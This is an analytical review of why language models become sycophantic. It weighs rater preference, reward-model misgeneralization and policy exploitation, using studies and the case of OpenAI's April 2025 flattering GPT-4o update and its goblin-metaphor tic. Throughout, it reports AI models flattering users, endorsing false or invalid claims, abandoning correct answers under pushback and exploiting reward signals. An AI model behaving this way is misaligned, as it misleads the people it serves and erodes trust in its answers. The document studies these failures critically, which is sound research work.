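This statistic provably equals the reward gap if raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity. In that case, a positive statistic means that weak optimization makes the policy more sycophantic, by the covariance result described earlier.

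The statistic depends on the starting policy as well as on the raters. Suppose a user believes that unused muscle turns into fat. Raters choose an agreeing reply over a blunt correction 60% of the time and over a gentle correction 45% of the time, which gives score differences of 0.41 and −0.20. If half the policy's corrections are blunt, the average difference is 0.10 and agreement grows. If only a quarter are blunt, the average is −0.05 and agreement shrinks, even with the same raters. A developer could therefore reduce this kind of sycophancy by teaching the starting policy to correct people more tactfully.

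Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour a reply that agrees with a false claim because it feels more supportive, even if they don't share the belief. Alternatively, raters may hold the same mistaken belief and choose the reply that matches it. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than independent raters do, but they don't test it.

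### Gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often three public reward models favour agreement with the user. The models have roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and were all trained on human comparisons. The prompts were questions from Sharma's evaluation set in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 responses, half under an instruction to support the user's view and half under an instruction to put factual accuracy first. Each reward model then scored every response.

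Agreeing responses had a higher average score than corrections on about 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, but whether training makes a policy more sycophantic overall also depends on the size of the score gaps.

The team then tested whether the gaps predict the effect of optimization. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-n selection to a different starting policy. As n increased, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap, as the theory predicts. This is evidence that the average gap matters more here than a few extreme scores, and that a gap measured on one policy's responses carries over to another's. But the same reward model defined the two groups and made the selections, so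 the test can't show where the gaps came from.

An existing RLHF checkpoint was also more sycophantic than its starting policy. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy against the reward models they had scored, so the gaps they measured may not have caused that increase.

### Do the gaps belong to the raters?

Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is "a feature of the preference distribution" and not a failure of reward modelling. Their theorems assume biased raters and derive a biased reward. Their experiment found biased rewards, but no people judged the 128 responses. Inferring from those rewards that raters are biased relies on the converse of what the theorems prove.

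The mathematics allows that step under a condition. The inequality behind their second theorem, which bounds the learned gap from below, works equally well the other way round:

raters' own gap ≥ learned reward gap − ε/(δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is again the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. If ε is 5 percentage points and the choice rates lie between 10% and 90% (δ = 0.1), the learned gap must exceed 0.56 to prove that raters favour agreement. A gap of 0.5 would be enough only if ε were below 4.5 points. Nobody has measured ε on these prompts, and it may well be larger than on ordinary data, because preference datasets contain few examples of users pressing the model to accept a trivia answer.

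The encouraging tone of the agreeing responses may account for part of the gaps, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length either. Some of the agreement may have been warranted. In one of the prompts they show, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in one of their templates the user suggests the correct answer.

### Preference data sorted by whether the user was right

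In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. Their grader, a language model, labels each claim as valid, invalid, contested or another category, then rates the response's agreeability from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). On 299 examples, its verdict on whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

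In three sets of human preference data, the grader was applied to conversations containing at least one claim. The margin is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Preference data | Who judged | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
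| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the user's role | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these margins weak, but the many ties make them look weaker than they are. Two additional graders found margins in the same direction. When two responses differed in agreeability, people chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. At β = 10, a 59% win rate multiplies a trait's odds by about 35. Unlike Sharma's regression, these comparisons don't hold other qualities equal, so people may have chosen some of the agreeable responses because they were better or fuller.

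The stronger objection to a broad rater preference comes from where the margins occur.

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or other people | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
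| Invalid, about morals or other people | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

HH-RLHF annotators clearly rewarded agreement with valid claims but hardly rewarded it when the user's moral judgment was wrong. Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred pushback in that case. Chatbot Arena voters, by contrast, favoured the more agreeable response most strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid. A reward model that learned this from Arena votes would reflect a real voter preference for agreement with invalid moral claims.

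High stakes also had no consistent effect. The margin was larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points versus 7.8) but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5). Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute such differences partly to what each project asked of its raters. An Arena visitor may pick the answer they personally like, while a rater for a project about diverse values may think harder about what a good answer should do. Raters' preference for agreement therefore varies with the task, so a finding about one dataset can't show why a model trained on another is sycophantic.

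### How sound choices could teach a bad habit

Bhattacharjee and colleagues remark that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still lead the model to associate agreement with reward more broadly. This would reconcile the findings above with sycophancy in models.

Suppose 80% of the claims in a dataset are valid, and raters value agreement at 0.6 when the claim is valid and at −0.4 when it isn't. A reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones assigns agreement a single value, and about 0.4 fits the raters' choices best. That is slightly too low for valid claims and 0.8 too high for invalid ones. If the starting policy endorses 20% of false claims, training on this reward at β = 4 raises that share to about 55%, whereas training on the raters' own preferences would have lowered it to about 5%.

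In this example the raters made no mistakes, and the reward model's error already appears on ordinary responses, so the source is reward model misgeneralization. Sharma's regression would still show that raters prefer agreement, because it also fits a single weight to all claims. The same data can therefore support both the conclusion that raters reward agreement and the conclusion that they reward it only when warranted.

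The remark is still a hypothesis, since the Meta team audited the preference labels without training a reward model on them. Shapira's gaps are consistent with it, because reward models that have learned to reward agreement in general would also favour agreement with some false claims. The gaps are equally consistent with raters being fooled by those particular claims.

### Rubrics that reward agreement

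A model can also become more sycophantic when no human rater is involved. Many developers replace some human choices with scores from a language model that follows a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Their request didn't mention agreement, but some rubrics equated the quality with agreement. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

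For each quality, the team trained Llama 3.2 3B once with a rubric that emphasized it and once with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the policies trained to emphasize a quality agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test conversations, compared with 36.93% for the others. This gap of 2.95 points had grown steadily from 0.34 at step 10, and emphasis led to more inappropriate agreement for all 20 qualities. A neutral rubric gave 37.89%, so emphasizing a quality added about 2 points and favouring its opposite removed about 1.

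The team chose the 20 qualities because a judge was likely to confuse them with agreement. With 20 randomly chosen qualities, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment shows that a rubric can make a policy more sycophantic, but not how often this happens in practice. Most of the inappropriate agreement was present whichever rubric the team used.

None of the three explanations fits sycophancy learned from an AI judge, because there are no raters whose choices the reward could misrepresent. The judge may have applied its rubric accurately, in which case the fault lies in the developers' instructions. A company that mixes human choices with AI judgments therefore can't assume that its raters caused a rise in sycophancy.

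Context at the time of use also affects agreement. In the same study, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models. Comparisons between a trained policy and its starting policy therefore have to use the same prompts and background information.

### What models bring from earlier training

If a model already sides with users before RLHF, raters can't be the only source of the behaviour. Earlier studies disagreed about whether models do this. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that these studies measured two different behaviours. One is deference to a claim that appears in the prompt next to the question, and the other is capitulation, in which a model gives an answer and then drops it when the user objects.

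One study tested 13 checkpoints with 7 to 8 billion parameters from five families of open models, following each family from its base model (trained only to predict text) to its released version. The questions were multiple-choice, so the researchers could read the model's probability for every option. For questions a model answered correctly, they recorded the right answer's lead over a particular wrong one, in log-odds. They then inserted a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" and recorded how much of this lead disappeared.

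How firmly a model holds an answer is separate from how much a user's suggestion sways it. For example, if a base model's correct answer leads the wrong one by 1 and a released model's leads by 4, a suggestion that takes 2 off both leads changes only the base model's answer. The suggestion moved both models equally. Yao and colleagues found that training after the base stage multiplied the lead by roughly 2 to 20, while accuracy mostly changed by a few points. A released model may therefore change its answers less often without being any less swayed by the user.

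All the base models deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's statement already moved them more than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Across ten such comparisons on four datasets, base models and the released models trained from them agreed on the direction of the difference in 196 of 200 cases. Part of the effect isn't deference, because mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. Some deference is also reasonable, since a specialist's word is evidence.

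When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they preferred by a small margin, and 6–52% of those they preferred by the largest margin. They gave way even more often when the reply named an alternative, changing 61–100% of their correct answers after "I think the answer is X", compared with 12–52% when the same statement came with the question. After that reply, some models abandoned the answers they preferred most strongly as often as those they preferred least.

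The stage at which capitulation appeared makes it harder to blame raters. In Tülu 3, the model fine-tuned on sample dialogues capitulated more than any later version, and preference training with DPO reduced capitulation. In OLMo 2, capitulation increased at every stage with an available checkpoint. Preference training therefore can't have started it in Tülu 3, though it may have contributed in OLMo 2. Human preferences could still have entered earlier, if the people or models that wrote the sample dialogues portrayed an assistant that gives in. Yao and colleagues did not trace which part of training caused the capitulation.

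Their experiment measures only single-letter answers from fairly small models and allows one objection, so results may differ in longer conversations. They also didn't evaluate any reward models. But an inherited habit of this size makes the raters' contribution harder to see. Since a reward gap has the most effect on a trait that is already common, even a slight preference for agreement could noticeably increase a habit that fine-tuning has established.

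It also limits one proposed repair. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs that is just large enough to keep the policy as sycophantic as it was before reinforcement learning:

penalty = (1/β) × log(average of e^(βr) over agreeing responses / average of e^(βr) over correcting responses)

The penalty is zero if this value is negative. If agreement adds 0.24 to every score, the penalty is 0.24. It cancels the growth in agreement whether raters or the reward model caused it. Of all the policies that avoid this growth, it produces the one closest to the ordinary RLHF result. But it doesn't reduce any tendency to agree that the model already had, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training. Shapira and colleagues have not yet tried it on a trained model.

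### Asking people about the same replies

To find out whether agreement with users' mistakes comes from raters or reward models, people need to judge the responses that the reward models scored. Shapira's prompts fall into two groups, those where a reward model scores agreement higher and those where it scores correction higher. Experimenters would rewrite the responses to match in length and tone, then recruit raters from the pool that produced the reward model's training data. About 540 choices in each group would usually be enough to tell a 56% preference from an even split, if they were spread over many prompts.

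If raters also choose the agreeing responses in the first group, at about the rate the scores predict, sycophancy on those prompts comes from rater preference. If they choose the corrections, the reward model has misgeneralized. Having some raters judge replies to prompts they wrote, and other raters judge replies to the same prompts, would also test the conjecture about prompt authors.

Testing the Meta team's hypothesis requires a second set of prompts in which the user is right. If the hypothesis is correct, raters will reward agreement with the true claims but not the false ones, while the reward model will reward both. Retraining the reward model on the same labels, with more weight on comparisons that involve false claims, should then shrink the gap. If the raters themselves prefer agreement with false claims, reweighting would leave the gap in place or widen it.

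Testing for policy exploitation requires strongly optimized replies, like the best-of-4,096 replies in Sharma's test. Raters would compare these with corrections selected just as strongly. If raters agreed with the reward model on ordinary replies but rejected the optimized ones, the optimization would have produced flattery that only the reward model scores highly.

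## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

Sycophancy became a public problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2) describes how the company trained and tested the update.

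OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. In the release notes, which BGR quotes, OpenAI promised better problem-solving in science and mathematics and "subtle changes" to how the model responds. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

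### A second reward beside the first

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, which measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Developers weight each signal, and the weighted combination determines what the policy learns.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies.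 It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

The covariance result from Shapira and colleagues shows how this could happen without any change in an individual reward model. Covariances add, so under two reward signals with weights w₁ and w₂,

total reward gap = w₁ × first signal's gap + w₂ × second signal's gap

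Suppose the primary signal scores flattering replies 0.2 lower than other replies, the feedback signal scores them 0.6 higher, and 20% of the starting policy's replies are flattering. The table shows the idealized result of training at β = 10. All the numbers are invented.

| Weight of primary signal | Weight of user feedback | Total reward gap | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
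| 100% | 0% | −0.20 | 3% |
| 80% | 20% | −0.04 | 14% |
| 70% | 30% | 0.04 | 27% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.12 | 45% |

Training reduces flattery when user feedback has less than 25% of the weight and increases it when the weight is higher. Each reward model gives a particular reply the same score in all four rows, so a developer who checked either model for new errors would find none.

Testing changes one at a time can also miss the problem. Suppose the total gap is −0.2 and three changes each raise it by 0.1. Any one change alone raises the share of flattering replies from 3% to 8%, well below the starting policy's 20%, but all three together raise it to 40%.

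OpenAI didn't publish the weights of its reward signals or say what the primary signal measured. It also didn't say whether it had lowered that signal's weight or just added the new reward. Adding a reward without lowering the others can also increase the optimization pressure, because the scores grow relative to any KL penalty.

The added reward can't be the whole explanation, because the version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the company went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. OpenAI kept GG because it had gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too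 sycophantic, and these included GG. Some of the flattery therefore predates the April update, though OpenAI has not published how often either version flattered its users.

### What users and expert testers thought before release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a new model on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. The company then ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their behaviour with that of other users. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. According to OpenAI, the results seemed to show that these users liked the model. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of HH, one of a handful of candidates tested, and were more likely to return to it daily. HH became the April update.

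Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, thought the update's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that this testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees gave the newspaper a different account, in which the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so it had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the favourable results from users, and it went with the users' results.

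The A/B test provided fresh human judgment of the trained policy's own replies. If the policy had merely exploited errors in the feedback reward, its real thumbs ratings should have been worse than that reward predicted. The favourable results therefore suggest that training faithfully captured rater preference, at least among the users in the test. But the test partly used the same kind of signal as the training, so it could show whether users approved of the replies but not whether thumbs ratings were a good thing to reward.

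The test also covered the whole update, so users may have liked HH for its problem-solving or memory and either put up with the flattery or not noticed it. OpenAI would have needed a matched-pair test to isolate the flattery. It published no win rates, so outsiders can't tell how strong the preference was.

The complaints after release don't refute the A/B result either. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so 50,000 complaints could have come from one user in 10,000 while most of the others were pleased. People who post complaints are also self-selected. The complaints do show that the average hid strong objections, and OpenAI later acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the signals to reveal sycophancy in enough detail.

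### An experiment on flattering advice

Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon have since tested whether people prefer flattering advice, though without using OpenAI's users or reward signals. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

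In the first two experiments, participants imagined having written one of four Reddit posts about a personal dispute. Other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read one reply, which either endorsed or faulted the poster's behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real past conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

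Participants then rated the advice and their own behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after approving replies than after disapproving ones. Trust is on a scale from 0 to 7, and the other ratings are from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, varied tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varied source (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
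| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

The preference for approval is moderate. In the live chat, the reported margin of error implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random participant with the approving adviser would rate its response higher than a random participant with the disapproving one about 59% of the time. People chose the more agreeable reply about as often in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because each of Cheng's participants saw only one kind of adviser. Still, as the earlier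 calculations showed, a preference of this size is enough for strong optimization to make a trait dominant.

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval in their experiments and left out a neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore don't show that people would prefer HH to an earlier GPT-4o, or flattery to a tactful correction. The live chats also concerned ambiguous conflicts, where no outside verdict established that the participant was wrong. Some participants may have rated the disapproving model lower because its instructions made it condemn them unfairly.

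The participants often failed to recognize flattery. Many called the approving model "objective" or "fair". In the paper's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people who had talked to the approving model mentioned objectivity about as often as those who had talked to the disapproving one. They suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, but they didn't test this. Such a shift would explain why some ChatGPT users were pleased in the A/B test while others objected strongly after the release, when people were joking about the flattery.

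Raters also don't see some of the harm that flattery does. In an exploratory analysis of the messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones. A thumbs rating records only how the user felt about the reply, so it doesn't measure the effect on a friend or relative who never got an apology.

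### Some raters, under some question, over some period

The groups that judged flattering models were answering different questions at different times.

| Who judged | What they judged | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in OpenAI's A/B test | Individual replies, and by returning, the service as a whole | Before release | Liked HH and returned more often |
| OpenAI's expert testers | Whether the model behaved as the company intended | Before release | Some found it slightly off |
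| Users who complained | Whatever had annoyed them | The first days after release | Rejected the flattery |
| Cheng's participants | Advice about a personal dispute | Immediately after reading or chatting | Preferred approval to disapproval |

A claim that raters prefer a trait is therefore incomplete without the raters, the question and the period. The same is true of claims about rater utility. If the feedback reward accurately recorded users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it was an accurate model of those users but not of the expert testers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make the same point about research datasets.

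A combined reward does not represent any single group of raters. Each signal can be checked against the people or rules it is meant to represent, but only the developers can decide how much each should count. For the April update, the evidence best supports a real preference for flattery among some users, which outweighed a signal that discouraged flattery under OpenAI's new mix of rewards. The feedback reward may also have misgeneralized. For example, users may have given a thumbs-up to correct answers that happened to be warm, and training on those ratings may have produced a reward for warmth itself. Exploitation could account for the most extreme praise, which would have been rare in earlier replies.

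OpenAI could have distinguished between rater preference, reward model misgeneralization and policy exploitation by publishing the feedback reward's scores beside users' choices on the same replies, for both HH and GG. Training runs that left out one change at a time would show how much each change contributed.

OpenAI proposed giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period may not be enough, since users in the A/B test were also more likely to return to HH daily. Some users stayed attached to GPT-4o for months. Futurism's *What Obsession?* reports that when OpenAI replaced it in August 2025 with GPT-5, a less validating model, many heavy users protested, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Others told OpenAI that the new model felt colder and that they had lost a friend.

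People may return to a chatbot even if its advice was bad for them, so return visits are an imperfect measure of good advice. OpenAI has since written that it is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and sent them goals that included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

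## Goblins in ChatGPT's metaphors

OpenAI published no reward scores for the flattering update, but a year later it published more about a smaller habit. Its models had begun putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes phrases that users reported, such as "ovens are filthy little goblins". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), posted on April 29, traces the habit to a single reward signal.

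### From complaints to one personality

The first clear signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

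Very little reward is needed to produce increases of that size. At β = 10, raters choosing the response with "goblin" 52.5% of the time would be enough to explain the 175% increase. OpenAI gave no absolute rates, so the increase could be from one response in a million to about three, or from one in a thousand to about three. The company was not alarmed at the time, and it says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

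A bigger rise came with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words clustered. ChatGPT users could pick a personality, which added a system prompt to their conversations. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of all other responses ((66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5)).

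That ratio doesn't show that training was responsible. The prompt itself asks for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI could measure the prompt's own effect by giving the starting policy the same questions with and without it. The post argues only that a habit from a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly.

### Comparing outputs within a task

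Mentions of goblins seemed to increase with each release, so OpenAI suspected the training that teaches models to follow personality instructions. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare model outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher.

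Comparing outputs within a task controls for differences between tasks. If game-design tasks invite goblins and also earn high scores, while tax questions do neither, goblins will correlate with high scores across all outputs even if no reward signal responds to the word. Within a single task, that correlation disappears. The total reward gap is the weighted sum of the signals' gaps, so examining each signal separately can show which ones contribute to it. Such an audit of the April 2025 update could have shown which of its rewards were higher for flattering responses.

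The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which the creature outputs scored higher. It would be the same whether they scored higher by 0.01 or by 2, though training would reinforce them far more with the larger gap. OpenAI writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards" for creature metaphors, but it published neither the size of the gap nor the weight of the Nerdy signal in the total reward.

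OpenAI also didn't say how many datasets it audited. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 leaning towards the creatures. If each dataset were equally likely to lean either way, at least 16 of the 21 would lean towards the creatures 1.3% of the time. But OpenAI was looking for whichever signal stood out, and if it had checked ten irrelevant signals, there would be about a 12% chance of at least one leaning this strongly. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because the signal that stood out was the one used to train the personality where the goblins clustered.

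The compared outputs shared a task but were not otherwise matched. An answer with a goblin in it probably has more jokes and metaphors than one without, so the signal may have rewarded the playfulness rather than the creature. Two edits to the line about ovens would separate these explanations. "Ovens are filthy" removes both the joke and the creature, while "ovens are filthy little crime scenes" removes the creature but keeps a joke. If the score falls only for the plain version, the signal rewards playfulness in general.

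Goblins would spread whether the training signal rewarded them specifically or rewarded playfulness in general, because training makes whole outputs more likely, including the word. The two cases would need different fixes, though, because a signal that rewards playfulness in general would promote some other playful tic after the goblins were gone. Bogdanovici predicts this kind of replacement in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*. OpenAI found other tic words in its data (raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons), which suggests that the reward was never specific to goblins.

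The method also requires someone to suspect a particular word first, and OpenAI suspected this one only because a researcher happened to notice it. Testing every word would produce false alarms. If the test used 21 datasets and 10,000 words had no effect on the score, about 130 of those words would still appear to raise the score in at least 16 datasets by chance. Ranking words by the size of the score gap would help.

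Another OpenAI team has tried an audit that doesn't require auditors to suspect a particular trait in advance. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write grading rubrics, and rewarded it when a second model following the rubric reproduced a reward model's preferences between responses. The resulting rubric describes what the reward model seems to favour. One reward model, trained on choices by people similar to ChatGPT's users, yielded a rubric that valued concrete output "even if minor inaccuracies" and a confident tone that affirmed the user's view. Its criterion for variety and creativity also credited unique phrasing, which could cover goblin metaphors without anyone noticing. The method would probably miss a preference for a rare word, because it learns a single rubric for a whole domain.

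### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model was working under the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared without the prompt. The company therefore tracked how often the model mentioned them in both conditions during training. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The absolute increases can still differ greatly. For example, if the rate tripled from 0.78% to 2.34% with the prompt, it might triple from 0.01% to 0.03% without it.

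The idealized solution can't produce this pattern, but a real policy shares its parameters across prompts, so training that makes "goblin" more likely in one kind of conversation can make it more likely wherever a playful comparison was already possible. Some other reward signal may instead have slightly favoured creature words in ordinary conversations. OpenAI published no figures for its other signals, and it says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would test whether that reward caused the pattern.

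Training a model in one setting often affects it in others. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models in a single setting, telling each that it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. Beliefs instilled there, such as the belief that it was worthless, persisted in all 30 combinations of model and new setting, at 44% to 88% of their original strength. The experiment did not reward a particular word, so these percentages are weak evidence of how far mentions of goblins should spread.

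The goblin habit could also pass to later models, because developers reuse model outputs as sample answers for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward for playful style favours some outputs that contain the tic, the tic becomes more common, and fine-tuning on those outputs makes the model more likely to produce it. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI says such outputs can also end up in preference data.

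In a loop like this, small rewards can make a habit much more common. If reinforcement learning triples a word's frequency in each model, and the next model's fine-tuning examples pass on the whole increase, the word is 27 times as common after three models.

The loop also makes the source harder to find. An investigator who compared a later model with its starting policy might see no growth in the habit during reinforcement learning and conclude that the model inherited it. That would be correct, but the cause would still be a reward given to an earlier model.

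### Repairs, and a model already in training

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions of "goblin" in GPT-5.4 Thinking then dropped, which the company attributes to retiring Nerdy. By OpenAI's figures, if Nerdy conversations had mentioned goblins only as often as other conversations did, total mentions would have been about two-thirds lower without any change to the model, so the drop isn't evidence that the underlying habit had weakened.

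GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblin metaphors. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy responses excluded. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* shows a unicorn that GPT-5.5 drew in text characters for OpenAI's chief scientist, which looks more like a goblin. The fine-tuning data are an obvious candidate for the cause, but OpenAI's post doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 was also trained with the Nerdy reward, so the effects of the data and the reward can't be separated.

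OpenAI gave Codex a standing instruction not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted it on April 28, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. Such an instruction hides the habit without removing it, and the explanation includes a command for users who want to run Codex without the ban.

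OpenAI has published no figures showing whether the deeper repairs worked. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a September note from OpenAI on its GPT-6 Sol and Luna models addresses stock terminology and awkward phrasing, but gives only selected examples and no rates. The review, which runs to October 1, found few comparable measurements for any developer's newest models. Even a clear fall in mentions of goblins would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data at the same time, and filtering out a word reduces its use whatever caused the model to favor it.

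### Whose taste the signal recorded

The evidence points to one reward signal as the cause, but OpenAI doesn't say how it built that signal. It may have been a reward model trained on human choices or a language model grading by a written rubric, the two designs that Sodhi and colleagues describe. Mother Jones attributes the goblins to high rankings from human evaluators, but OpenAI doesn't mention evaluators in its post.

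All three explanations remain possible if the reward signal was trained on people's choices, but none applies if it was a rubric, as with the rubrics that made Llama more agreeable. The table shows how the earlier tests apply to what OpenAI reported.

| Test | What OpenAI reported | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the preference data | Nothing | Whether human choices trained the signal, and how often they favoured creature metaphors |
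| Matched pairs | Scores for outputs that share a task | Outputs edited to differ only in the creature, with people's choices between them |
| Fresh human judgments | Complaints from users and reports from employees | People's choices between outputs that the signal also scored |
| Sweep of optimization pressure | Mention rates during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt | Runs at several strengths, with human judgments of each |
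| Retrained reward model | Nothing | A second version of the Nerdy signal |
| Fresh labels and repeated training | Signal removed and data filtered, with no published result | A run with the signal refitted to new choices |

The complaints don't rule out that the model learned a preference raters really had. OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming, and that the habit became hard to miss across model generations. Raters who saw one answer at a time may have enjoyed each goblin, and Zamaraeva and colleagues make a similar conjecture about "rather than". Researchers therefore need to test reactions to repetition separately, for example by showing people ten Nerdy replies with a goblin in one, and another ten with a goblin in five.

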